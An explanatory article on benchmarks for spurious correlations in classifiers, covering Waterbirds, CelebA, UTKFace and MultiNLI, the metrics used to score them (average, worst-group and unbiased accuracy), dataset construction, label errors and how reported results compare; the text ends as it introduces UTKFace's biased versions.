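# Four benchmarks for spurious correlations in classifiers: Waterbirds, CelebA, UTKFace and MultiNLI

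## What a spurious correlation benchmark measures

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the cases that matter later. A classifier (a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes) may learn such a pattern instead of what its makers intended. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites pneumonia-recognition networks that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on the disease. Researchers have studied the problem under names such as shortcuts, dataset bias and group robustness. A benchmark for spurious correlations combines a dataset containing a misleading pattern that researchers have identified in advance with a way of scoring classifiers that shows whether they depend on that pattern.

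Four datasets recur in research on spurious correlations. In Waterbirds, the classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds in composite photographs, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. CelebA is a large collection of celebrity portraits; the usual task is to recognise blond hair, and the misleading cue is gender. UTKFace contains faces labelled with age, race and gender, and researchers pick one label to predict and another to serve as the cue. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs. The classifier must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" and "nothing" appear far more often in the contradictions.

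### One hundred photographs

Suppose a training set holds 100 photographs of cows and camels. The cows stand on grass and the camels on sand, with five exceptions. A simple rule could ignore the animal and label every photograph with grass "cow" and every photograph with sand "camel".

| Group | Photographs | Background rule answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 48 | cow | 48 |
| Cows on sand | 2 | camel | 0 |
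| Camels on grass | 3 | cow | 0 |
| Camels on sand | 47 | camel | 47 |

The rule is right 95 times out of 100, and wrong about every cow on sand and every camel on grass.

The animal is the *label*, written y, which the classifier has to predict. The background is the *spurious attribute*, written a, which is a property of the input that correlates with the label in training but should not decide the prediction. A *group* is the set of all examples that share one label and one attribute value, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The 95 photographs whose background predicts the correct animal are *bias-aligned*. The other five are *misaligned*, which many papers call "bias-conflicting".

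Engineers normally train a classifier by *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. They search for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), where the loss ℓ grows as the prediction for input xᵢ gets worse. Each example has the same weight regardless of its group, so the misaligned photographs in the invented set carry 5% of the weight. A network that already uses the background can reduce its average loss only a little by learning the shape of a camel.

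A correlation in the data does not always do harm. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on handwritten digits, coloured so that nearly every image of a given digit had the same colour. When the label was the digit and the attribute was the colour, accuracy on test images without the correlation was 50.3%, against 96.4% for a network trained on uncorrelated data. When they swapped the label and attribute, the figures were 99.97% and 100%. They concluded that the attribute hurts only if it is easier to learn than the label. In *SelecMix* (2022), ordinary training on UTKFace showed a similar asymmetry, reaching 74.1% when the label was gender and the attribute was age, and 92.0% when they were swapped. This is weaker evidence because the comparison lacks a network trained on uncorrelated faces, and age, as defined in the experiment, may have been easier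 to predict than gender.

### Three accuracies

Let acc(g) be the share of test examples in group g that a classifier gets right, and p(g) the group's share of the data. *Average accuracy* is Σ p(g)·acc(g), which is ordinary accuracy and is dominated by large groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the smallest acc(g). *Unbiased accuracy* is the plain mean of acc(g) over the groups, so two cows on sand count as much as 48 on grass. The background rule has an average accuracy of 95%, a worst-group accuracy of 0% and an unbiased accuracy of (100 + 0 + 0 + 100)/4 = 50%. With two equally weighted labels, random guessing would also score 50%, so this is a fair score for a rule that ignores the animal.

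The second and third metrics both expose the background rule, but they are not interchangeable. Add two more invented classifiers and test all three on a large number of new photographs, with the groups in the same proportions as before:

| | Cows on grass | Cows on sand | Camels on grass | Camels on sand | Average | Worst-group | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background rule | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 0% | 50% |
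| Classifier A | 99% | 60% | 95% | 98% | 97.6% | 60% | 88% |
| Classifier B | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A has higher unbiased accuracy than B, but B has much higher worst-group accuracy. Even the background rule has higher average accuracy than B. Unbiased accuracy lets high scores in some groups make up for a low score in another, so a classifier with 100% accuracy in three groups and 0% in the fourth still scores 75%. Whether A or B is better depends on whether that trade-off is acceptable, which is more a question of how the classifier will be used than of statistics.

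A similar reversal occurs in real results. Nam and colleagues compared their own method, which gives extra weight to examples that a deliberately biased network finds hard, with group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group. The task was to detect heavy makeup in CelebA, with gender as the attribute. Their method had the higher unbiased accuracy (66.2% against 64.9%), but group DRO was more accurate on the misaligned examples alone (50.2% against 45.5%). They attributed the difference to what group DRO optimizes. The margins of 1.3 and 4.8 points are only slightly larger than the variation they report for their own method over three runs (1.2 and 4.3 points), so the result illustrates the point but is not strong evidence for it.

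Some papers report unbiased accuracy and accuracy on the misaligned examples but omit worst-group accuracy, which can be no higher than the accuracy on the misaligned examples. In *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning*, Hong and Yang report 79.0% and 59.0% for an ordinary network that recognises blond hair in a subset of CelebA, so its worst-group accuracy is at most 59.0% and may be a good deal lower. For gender in UTKFace, with age as the spurious attribute, the figures are 72.3% and 46.5%. If both figures weight their groups equally, the network scored about 98% on the aligned faces and slightly below chance on the others.

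Average accuracy depends on the proportions of the groups in the test set. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) split the Waterbirds test birds evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups would have enough examples. They then calculated average accuracy by weighting each group's test accuracy by its share of the *training* set. Skipping this weighting gives a different and usually lower number that is also called average accuracy.

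All three metrics use held-out examples, which matters because a network can fit the rare training examples and still misclassify most new ones like them. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to convergence with ERM on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, and the networks fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples even in the worst group. On the CelebA test set, however, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

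Every score except average accuracy depends on the choice of groups. UrbanCars, a dataset of vehicle images, has two spurious attributes, the background and an object beside the car. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, fitted a linear classifier to the features of a frozen image network and scored it using three different groupings. Its worst-group accuracy was 68.6% with groups based on the background, 65.3% with groups based on the object, and 38.7% with groups based on both. A good score on Waterbirds is evidence that a classifier does not rely on the background, but it tells us little about whether the classifier relies on other cues.

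### When an example counts as aligned

Groups are defined by a label and an attribute value, but dividing examples into aligned and misaligned also requires deciding which label each attribute value indicates. This is obvious for cows and camels. Nam and colleagues define an example as bias-aligned if a rule based on the attribute alone classifies it correctly, and their controlled datasets have as many attribute values as labels, matched one to one. Mertia and colleagues use a somewhat looser condition, in which most examples of each label share an attribute value that occurs in only a minority of the examples of any other label. If two examples have the same attribute value but different labels, then one is always aligned and the other misaligned, as with a cow on grass and a camel on grass.

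Waterbirds meets this condition. MultiNLI cannot be matched one to one, since it has three labels and only two attribute values, negation or no negation. A negation word points to contradiction, but the absence of one doesn't clearly point to any label. By the group counts in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), the training pairs without negation are 35% entailment, 35% neutral and 30% contradiction. Entailment leads neutral by only 746 pairs out of more than 190,000. Read literally, Nam and colleagues' definition would make every entailment pair without negation aligned and every neutral pair without negation misaligned, which is absurd given so small a lead.

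CelebA fails even though it has two labels and two attribute values. The same counts imply that about 98% of the men and about 76% of the women in the training set are not blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everybody. A blond woman is therefore classed as misaligned, although most people would consider her the typical aligned example. Hong and Yang noticed that both hair classes contain more women than men, and they removed images until the two classes had different majority genders. Their CelebA results therefore come from a different training set than the one Sagawa and colleagues used.

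*Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a third category for such cases, "bias-neutral" examples, which have no biased attribute values. An attribute value is biased if the distribution of labels among examples with that value differs from the distribution in the whole dataset by more than a set threshold, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The share of examples with a biased value is the *prevalence* of the bias. With a threshold of 0.1, the paper reports a prevalence of 1 in the constructed benchmarks it examined, 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and 0.15 for race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a dataset of reoffending scores.

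The invented photographs behave like the constructed benchmarks, since both backgrounds are strongly informative and the prevalence is 1. The same calculation on the MultiNLI counts gives a prevalence of about 0.07, because only the pairs with a negation word have a biased value and the remaining 93% have a neutral value. Worst-group accuracy over the six MultiNLI groups is still well defined, but accuracy on the misaligned examples is defined only if the user first specifies how to treat the 93%.

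### Two research traditions

The two ways of dividing the data belong to two lines of research. Work on group robustness generally follows Sagawa and colleagues. It starts from known groups and reports worst-group accuracy alongside average accuracy, usually on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. *SAGE* (2026) still follows this convention, defining its main metric as the lowest test accuracy over all combinations of label and attribute. Work on debiasing, including an early and influential paper by Nam and colleagues, divides examples into aligned and misaligned ones and reports unbiased accuracy, often on CelebA and UTKFace as well as on artificial sets such as coloured digits. Its test sets commonly hold equal numbers of examples for every combination of label and attribute, so ordinary accuracy on them equals unbiased accuracy.

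For images, both lines use a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, but with different numbers of layers. Sagawa and colleagues used the 50-layer version, ResNet-50, while Nam and colleagues (for CelebA) and Hong and Yang (for both face datasets) used the 18-layer version, ResNet-18. For text, the standard choice is BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text and then adapted to a task. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) keeps to ResNet-50 and BERT, citing their use in most earlier work. These networks are small and old by the standards of 2026, and they are useful here mainly because they make new results comparable with old ones. Some recent work, including that of Mertia and colleagues, leaves a large pretrained network unchanged and adjusts only what comes after it.

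The traditions now overlap. *Marginal Debiased Network for Fair Visual Recognition* (2024) reports both unbiased and worst-group accuracy on CelebA. On UTKFace, with gender as the target and age as the attribute, it reports worst-group accuracy of 61.2% for its method, compared with 38.7% for an earlier one. Mertia and colleagues use the terminology of debiasing and the metric of group robustness.

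Two papers can use the same dataset and still report results that are not comparable. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, tabulated the set-ups of four earlier debiasing papers. They found that the papers used different datasets and networks, and that three of the four did not explain how the researchers had chosen their settings. Their own experiments include Waterbirds with 5% misaligned training images, the proportion in the original dataset. With ordinary training, an 18-layer network that started from random parameters reached 73.2% accuracy on an unbiased test set. Sagawa and colleagues report 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training of a pretrained 50-layer network on Waterbirds. All three figures can be correct, but none can serve as a baseline for a method tested under the other set-up.

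## Waterbirds: birds pasted onto chosen backgrounds

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another, so they could choose how often each kind of bird appeared in front of water. In CelebA and MultiNLI, the correlation was already present in data that other people had collected. Control over the backgrounds makes Waterbirds convenient for experiments, but pasting gives the images flaws that ordinary photographs lack.

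### From photographs to four groups

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which covers 200 species and, according to *Automated dataset generation for image recognition using the example of taxonomy* (2018), contains 11,788 photographs. Each photograph has a species label and a segmentation mask that marks the bird's pixels. Sagawa and colleagues grouped the species into two classes, waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds are the seabirds (albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns) and a second set that they call waterfowl (gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and the Pacific loon). Every other species is labeled a landbird, including the kingfishers, because the label depends on this list rather than on where a bird spends its time.

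They then used the mask to crop each bird and placed it on a scene from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of location. The water backgrounds come from the categories "ocean" and "natural lake", and the land backgrounds from "bamboo forest" and "broadleaf forest". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds are on land backgrounds. The other 5% of each are the misaligned examples. Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official training and test split, and set aside a random 20% of the training photographs for validation.

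| Group | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 100% | 1,199 | 5,794 |

These counts follow Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, with one correction. The paper gives 2,225 for each of the two landbird groups in the test set, which is probably a misprint for 2,255. Using 2,225 leaves the three sets 60 short of CUB's 11,788 photographs, and using 2,255 makes the total match.

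Other papers give slightly different numbers for the two large training groups. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* lists 3,486 landbirds on land and 1,069 waterbirds on water. Its totals for training and validation together match those of Sagawa and colleagues (4,615 landbirds and 1,379 waterbirds), so the two papers seem to describe different random splits of the same photographs. According to the notes that accompany the original code, *group DRO*, rerunning the generating script does not reproduce the released dataset because the random seeds differ, which could explain the different splits. The validation sets differ much more. The one in the whitening paper is as skewed as its training set, with only 13 waterbirds on land, whereas Sagawa and colleagues describe a balanced one. The figures to quote for the standard dataset are therefore 3,498 landbirds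 on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water.

### Balanced validation and test sets

In the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues split each label evenly between the two backgrounds but did not equalize the labels, so landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by about 3.5 to one. Without the even split, the test set would contain about 64 waterbirds on land instead of 642. If a classifier gets 90% of these birds right, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 1.2 points with 642 images, but would be almost 4 points with 64. Only the makers of an artificial dataset can enlarge a rare group this way. The number of blond men in CelebA is limited by the available photographs.

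The even division is also why average accuracy on Waterbirds must be reweighted to the training proportions, as described earlier. Without reweighting, a rule that uses only the background would score 50% instead of 95%. SpuCo, a software package for experiments on spurious correlations, reweights in the same way for its own datasets.

Balancing the validation set also affects tuning, because researchers choose settings such as the learning rate and the length of training by comparing validation scores. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a validation set would normally be a random part of the available training data, with the same skew. They balanced theirs to get stable settings for comparing methods, and they expected tuning for worst-group accuracy to be harder and noisier without this. In the whitening paper's split, for example, one mistake in a group of 13 images changes that group's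 accuracy by 7.7 points. With 133 images, the change is 0.75 points.

The balanced validation set also helps methods that use no group labels. A network that relies heavily on the background will do badly on half of the validation images, which lowers even its plain validation accuracy. The same network would score very well on a validation set with the training proportions. Of the four benchmarks that Hill and colleagues studied, which include CelebA and MultiNLI, Waterbirds is the only one whose held-out data differ in this way from the training data. In their own experiments on retraining the last layer, they took the held-out Waterbirds images from the training set instead of the validation set, which removes the advantage. Results that depend on the standard validation set probably overstate how well a method would do on a new problem, where nobody has balanced the data in advance.

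The number of validation images with group labels can also matter. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) reports results for Just Train Twice, a method that trains a second network with extra weight on the images the first one misclassified and uses group labels only for tuning. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7% with labels for the whole validation set and 86.9% with labels for a tenth of it, but 76.0% with labels for a twentieth. A twentieth is about 60 images, of which six or seven would be waterbirds on land. On CelebA, where a twentieth is still almost 1,000 images, worst-group accuracy did not fall.

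### An easy cue, and the side effects of pasting

Waterbirds isolates a single cue, the background, which is visible and occupies different pixels from the bird. The background is also easy to learn, because telling two kinds of forest from two kinds of open water is simpler than learning what puffins, pelicans and mallards have in common. Only 56 training images show a waterbird on land, roughly one for each waterbird species, so training gives a network little evidence that the background can be misleading.

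Pretrained networks also represent backgrounds strongly. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) pasted objects onto Places scenes to make 300,000 composites. They compared a network's output vector for each composite with the sum of its vectors for the object alone and the scene alone. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, both vision-language models that learn from captioned pictures. Networks of the same size trained in other ways scored between 0.66 and 0.75. In SigLIP 2 especially, the scene is close to a separate term added to the bird's vector, and a simple classifier can easily pick up that term.

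The ResNet-50 results in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* are consistent with this. Whitening rescales a network's features so that they have equal variance in every direction. Doing this before fitting a linear classifier raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points, although whitening uses no information about backgrounds. A plausible explanation is that the background accounts for much of the variance in the original features and an ordinary linear classifier relies more on high-variance directions.

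A cue that occupies its own pixels is also unusually easy to remove. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a method that uses a detector to separate foreground from background. To train the detector for Waterbirds, an annotator marked rough masks on 287 images, which took a little over four hours. Gender cannot be cut out of a portrait this way, and Zaazou and Thomas say that their own method, which also depends on separating foreground from background, would not work on CelebA. A method can therefore succeed on Waterbirds but fail when the spurious attribute is part of the object itself.

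Pasting gives each bird an artificial edge, and a loose mask may also leave a rim of the original scene, such as a strip of sea around a gull placed in a bamboo forest. It is unclear how much networks exploit these traces. Zaazou and Thomas tested a related question when they made their own pasted birds for training. Enlarging the masks to include some of the old background lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 89.9%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs, so slightly loose masks apparently do little harm, at least for their method. Replacing the masks with rectangular boxes lowered accuracy to 82.5%.

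Some backgrounds are ambiguous too. Photographs of lakes often include the shore, and Ghosal and Li show Waterbirds images with both land and water in the background. They argue that assigning such an image to one group loses information and can penalize the network unfairly. Their variant of group DRO uses the validation images to estimate each image's probability of belonging to each group. It reached 91.0% worst-group accuracy, against 90.7% for ordinary group DRO, and both figures vary by more than 0.5 points between runs. The variant has the advantage of needing far fewer group labels, but the comparison gives little reason to think that ambiguous backgrounds lower accuracy.

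### Wrong labels and a corrected version

A more serious problem is that some labels are wrong. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found that some Places scenes already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" might show both a landbird and a waterbird. They removed such images by hand. They also found landbirds labelled as waterbirds because of similarities between species names, and corrected the labels.

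The second error probably comes from searching species names for strings of letters such as "tern", which also occurs in the names of three landbirds, Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee. The counts support this explanation. The official list of waterbirds covers 43 CUB species, but the training and validation sets contain 1,379 waterbirds, which is about 46 species at CUB's usual 30 training photographs each. If only these three species are mislabelled, about one "waterbird" in fifteen is a landbird. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would then score only about 93% on waterbirds on land, although a network trained on the same labels could learn the three exceptions.

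Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report that ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% on the corrected dataset, compared with 60% in the original paper. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction, because the 60% comes from Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, with their training settings, rather than from a new run on the uncorrected images. Three mislabelled species could directly account for at most six or seven of the 21 points. Group DRO scored 89.3% on the corrected images, no better than its published results on the original ones. Different training settings may therefore explain much of the gain. Measuring the correction's effect would require training the same network in the same way on both versions.

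Correcting the dataset changes how much room there is to improve on ordinary training. Under Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' settings, only 8.5 points separate ordinary training from group DRO, and their own method falls in between at 86.4%. It hides the parts of the image that a trained network relies on most, then briefly trains the network on the masked images. A score on the corrected version should be compared with a baseline from the same version. Many researchers avoid this difficulty by keeping the old labels. Hill and colleagues, for example, mention the errors in a footnote and use the uncorrected dataset.

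CUB also has labeling errors. Its images came from Flickr, and paid online workers filtered them without expert supervision. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) describes a corrected version, CUB++, which omits 119 images whose true species is not among the 200. The corrected labels raised species classification accuracy by 2–3% for every method tested. The effect on Waterbirds should be smaller, because confusing two gull species doesn't change the waterbird label.

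### Perfect correlation and vision-language models

In the version known as Waterbirds-100%, all the waterbirds in the training and validation sets appear on water and all the landbirds on land, while the test set remains balanced. The original has 240 training images in which the bird and background don't match, so a method can in principle learn that the bird predicts the label better than the background does. In Waterbirds-100%, both predict the training labels equally well, so a method can succeed only with information from outside the training labels about which one the researchers meant.

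Zaazou and Thomas supply that information with a method called background-invariant anchor pre-training. They cut out a bird, paste it onto ten random scenes, and pass the ten composites through a frozen copy of the network. The average of the ten output vectors, rescaled to length one, becomes the bird's "anchor". Because the scenes are random, averaging cancels most of the differences between backgrounds and keeps what the composites share, which is the bird. They then train the network to give every new composite of that bird a vector close to its anchor. Finally, they freeze the network and fit a linear classifier on Waterbirds in the ordinary way.

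They also trained a control on the same composites with ordinary classification, to check whether the random backgrounds alone would be enough. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent for the original version, in which 95% of images are aligned, and for the version in which all are.

| Method | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts only, no training | 51.3 | 51.3 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
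| Linear classifier on frozen features | 61.6 | 24.5 | 67.4 | 21.9 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 72.6 | 23.8 | 70.3 | 19.4 |
| AFR | 89.1 | – | 91.3 | – |
| DFR | 91.3 | – | 92.2 | – |
| Control with random backgrounds | 82.7 | 71.4 | 88.3 | 76.8 |
| Anchor pre-training | 92.1 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |

DFR refits the last layer on equal numbers of examples from every group, and AFR refits it with more weight on examples the network predicts poorly. Zaazou and Thomas leave both out of the 100% columns because such methods fail without misaligned examples.

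The first three rows show that modern pretraining has not solved the problem. Without training on Waterbirds, both models are close to chance on their worst group. Part of the difficulty may be the task itself, because CLIP recognized only 75% of waterbirds from text prompts even after anchor pre-training. But a linear classifier trained on perfectly correlated data does far worse than chance, so it usually classifies by the background when the bird and background don't match.

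On the original version, Waterbirds-95%, the best methods now score too close together to rank. Anchor pre-training beats DFR by 0.8 points with CLIP and by 1.0 with SigLIP 2, but its results vary by about a point between runs. The worst group has at most 2,255 test images and often only 642, which adds about a point of uncertainty at this level of accuracy. The benchmark still separates ordinary training from methods that use information about groups or backgrounds.

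Scores on Waterbirds-100% range from about 20% to 93%, but the differences partly reflect how much information each method uses. Anchor pre-training uses CUB's masks, which show exactly which pixels to ignore. Zaazou and Thomas excluded all validation and test birds from this stage, so it uses only birds from the Waterbirds training set. However, it places them in front of many kinds of scenery, so the correlation between bird and background is perfect only in the final step.

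The control is the fairer comparison, and its results depend heavily on the starting network. In a separate test at 100%, the control reached 64.1% with CLIP weights trained on the public LAION collection and 87.4% with OpenAI's original weights. Anchor pre-training scored 92.2% and 91.1%. Its advantage is 28 points in the first case and less than 4 in the second, where results varied by almost 5 points between runs. Anchor pre-training appears to make the result less sensitive to the choice of network.

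A high score on pasted birds does not always carry over to natural photographs. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two arbitrary vectors, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds, worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on pasted images but fell to 11.7% on a real-world task. With the proper anchors, the method improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the unmodified networks on two pairs of bird species in CounterAnimal, a collection of natural photographs. But it also reduced CLIP's accuracy at recognizing an ocean scene from 81% to 1%.

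## CelebA and UTKFace: face photographs with correlated attributes

CelebA and UTKFace consist of real photographs, so they have none of the pasted edges and mismatched scenery of Waterbirds. Neither dataset was created to study spurious correlations. The usual CelebA task relies on a correlation between hair colour and gender that was already in the photographs, whereas researchers who use UTKFace create a correlation by selectively leaving out photographs. Some researchers do this with CelebA too, so their results are for a different benchmark with the same name.

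### Hair colour and gender in CelebA

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. According to the appendix to *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, by Park, Lee and colleagues, the photographs come from an earlier collection whose makers searched the web for celebrities' names. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no annotations. Some record what the person is wearing, such as a hat or lipstick, and others describe the hair or face, such as bangs or a pointy nose. A few are matters of opinion, such as "attractive". Any annotation can serve as the label and any other as the spurious attribute.

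Sagawa and colleagues chose blond hair as the label and gender as the attribute. They call the classes "blond" and "dark", but "dark" contains everyone the annotators did not mark as blond, presumably including bald people. They kept the official split, which has 162,770 photographs for training and about 20,000 each for validation and test. In the counts below, "men" are the people annotators marked as male, and "women" are everyone else.

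| Group | Training images | Share of all images | Share of that gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 98.0% |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 75.8% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 24.2% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 2.0% |

Blond men are the only rare group in this version of CelebA. In Waterbirds each class has its own small group, but here the non-blond women, who correspond to the landbirds on water, are the largest group. Treating blond hair as the expected value for women and other hair as the expected value for men makes 45% of the training set misaligned. Accuracy on the misaligned examples would then average the largest group with the smallest, so worst-group accuracy is the more informative score.

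The shortage of blond men also makes that score noisy. If the test set has the same proportions as the training set, it contains about 170 of them. At 88% accuracy on this group, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### Can gender mislead the classifier?

Hong and Yang (2021, appendix) object that a model cannot tell from gender alone whether somebody is blond, because women are the majority in both hair classes (94% of the blond people and 52% of the others). This is true of a rule that uses only gender, but a network also uses the hair, and gender can change how it interprets the hair. Suppose that the hair in a photograph is L times as likely to look that way on a blond person as on a non-blond one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the person is blond are L × 22,880/71,629 for a woman and L × 1,387/66,874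 for a man. To make as few errors as possible, a classifier should predict "blond" when the odds exceed one, which requires L to be above 3.1 for a woman but above 48 for a man. This assumes that blond hair looks the same on men and women, which is only roughly true. The calculation still shows how a network can use gender to improve its average accuracy while rejecting many blond men whose hair it would have accepted on a woman.

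The scarcity of blond people of either gender could also explain part of the problem. They make up only 15% of the training set, so a classifier can score well by rarely predicting "blond". Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, cite earlier work in which simply balancing the two hair classes was a strong baseline on CelebA. But a general bias against predicting "blond" should affect women as well as men.

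*Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* (Seo, Lee and Han, 2021) reports results that help separate the two explanations. An ordinary ResNet-18 had an unbiased accuracy of 80.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.0%, so the other three groups averaged 93.6%. If blond men were the worst group, accuracy on blond women was at least 80.7%, which is the figure if the network classified every non-blond person correctly. Class imbalance alone is unlikely to produce a 40-point gap between blond women and blond men. Blond men may also be harder to recognise, perhaps because their hair is often shorter, but that cannot be the main reason for the gap, because the same network reached 87.9% on its worst group when Seo and colleagues trained it with group DRO.

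The original CelebA task therefore still has some use despite Hong and Yang's objection, but the objection shows that the task differs in kind from recognizing cows on grass, where the background alone gives the answer.

### Discarding non-blond women

Hong and Yang's remedy was to remove images at random until each hair class had a different majority gender.

| Group | Official training set | Hong and Yang's training set |
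|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 53,577 |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 1,558 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 18,279 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 1,098 |
| Total | 162,770 | 74,512 |

Three of the groups are smaller by about a fifth, probably because Hong and Yang set aside a fifth of the official training set for validation. Their counts for the other CelebA task total 130,216, exactly 80% of the 162,770 images in the official training set. The deliberate removal affected only the non-blond women. Park, Jung and colleagues, who followed the same procedure, list 57,214 non-blond women before the removal and 1,558 after it, a loss of 97%.

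Gender alone now predicts hair colour well, since 92% of the remaining women are blond and 98% of the men are not. In the calculation above, the threshold for men rises only from 48 to 49, but the threshold for women reverses. The classifier should now call a woman blond unless her hair's appearance is about 12 times as likely for a non-blond person as for a blond one. Non-blond women, an easy group in the original dataset, become a second difficult group. The reduced version therefore has the same structure as Waterbirds, with one rare group in each class, which makes accuracy on the misaligned examples a sensible score.

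Reducing the dataset makes the training set 43% smaller and leaves nine in ten of the women blond. Park, Jung and colleagues tested their own method on both versions, using labels for only a tenth of the training images. Its worst-group accuracy was 80.8% on the full dataset and 75.1% on the reduced one. They describe the second figure as worst-group accuracy in one place and as accuracy on the misaligned examples in another, so the drop in worst-group accuracy may be larger.

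Hong and Yang's other CelebA task is the heavy-makeup task of Nam and colleagues, which needs no such removal. Their training set has 49,804 women with heavy makeup and 25,789 without, compared with 163 men with it and 54,460 without. Two thirds of the women wear heavy makeup and almost none of the men do, so the most common label differs by gender.

The drawback is that very few of the photographs show men with makeup. A test set of 20,000 images with the same proportions would contain about 25 of them. One photograph would then change that group's accuracy by four points and the unbiased accuracy by one. Nam and colleagues found that their method beat group DRO by 1.3 points in unbiased accuracy on this task, but that lead could come from one or two photographs. Seo and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 17.3% for ordinary training, which would correspond to about four photographs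 classified correctly.

### How many attributes go with gender?

Many CelebA labels besides hair colour and makeup appear to be spuriously correlated with gender. Seo and colleagues kept gender as the attribute and considered each of the other 39 annotations as a label. They excluded seven (five o'clock shadow, baldness, rosy cheeks, sideburns, goatee, moustache and necktie) because the smallest group had fewer than ten test images. For each of the remaining 32, they trained an ordinary network and compared its overall accuracy with its unbiased accuracy. They inferred a spurious correlation with gender if the gap was larger than about five points, as it was for 26 of the 32. The six exceptions were attractiveness, smiling, an open mouth, high cheekbones, eyeglasses and black hair.

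Worst-group accuracy varied greatly between labels in the larger set. It was 85.1% when the label was "wearing a hat" but 2.7% when the label was "wearing a necklace".

The figure of 26 needs some care, because the test also picks up rare labels that have nothing to do with gender. For example, a label might apply to 5% of men and 5% of women, and a classifier might recognise 60% of these people and be right about 99% of the rest, regardless of gender. Its overall accuracy would be 97% and its unbiased accuracy 79.5%. This gap of more than 17 points comes entirely from the rarity of the label. The same effect may explain part of the gap for blurry photographs and double chins.

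The test can also miss a strong correlation. In the training counts from Park, Lee and colleagues, annotators marked 68% of the women as attractive but only 28% of the men. Seo and colleagues still place attractiveness among the six labels without a spurious correlation. About half of all the people have this label, so the groups are less extreme in size and overall accuracy stays close to unbiased accuracy. Park, Lee and colleagues, who study fairness, use attractiveness as one of their main CelebA labels because classifiers treat men and women differently on it.

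Comparing label frequencies directly would be a better test of whether a label correlates with gender. By that test, several other labels clearly do too. Annotators recorded a big nose for 42% of the men and 10% of the women, and bags under the eyes for 35% of the men and 10% of the women. CelebA contains many correlations with gender, but 26 is the number of labels on which ordinary networks perform unevenly, for whatever reason.

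### UTKFace and its biased versions

UTKFace is much smaller than CelebA. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) describes it as containing about 20,000 faces labeled for age, gender and race. It combines photographs from two older collections, MORPH and CACD (which consists of celebrities), with the results of Google and Bing searches. UTKFace has no standard biased version, so each research group picks a label and an attribute, splits each into two classes, and removes images until the two are correlated.

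Hong and Yang made two versions, both with gender as the label and 64 by 64 pixel images. In the first, the attribute is age, with people aged 20 or over in one class and children aged 10 or under in the other. They left out everyone aged 11 to 19. In the second, the attribute is race, reduced to white and non-white. The table gives the training counts for both versions.

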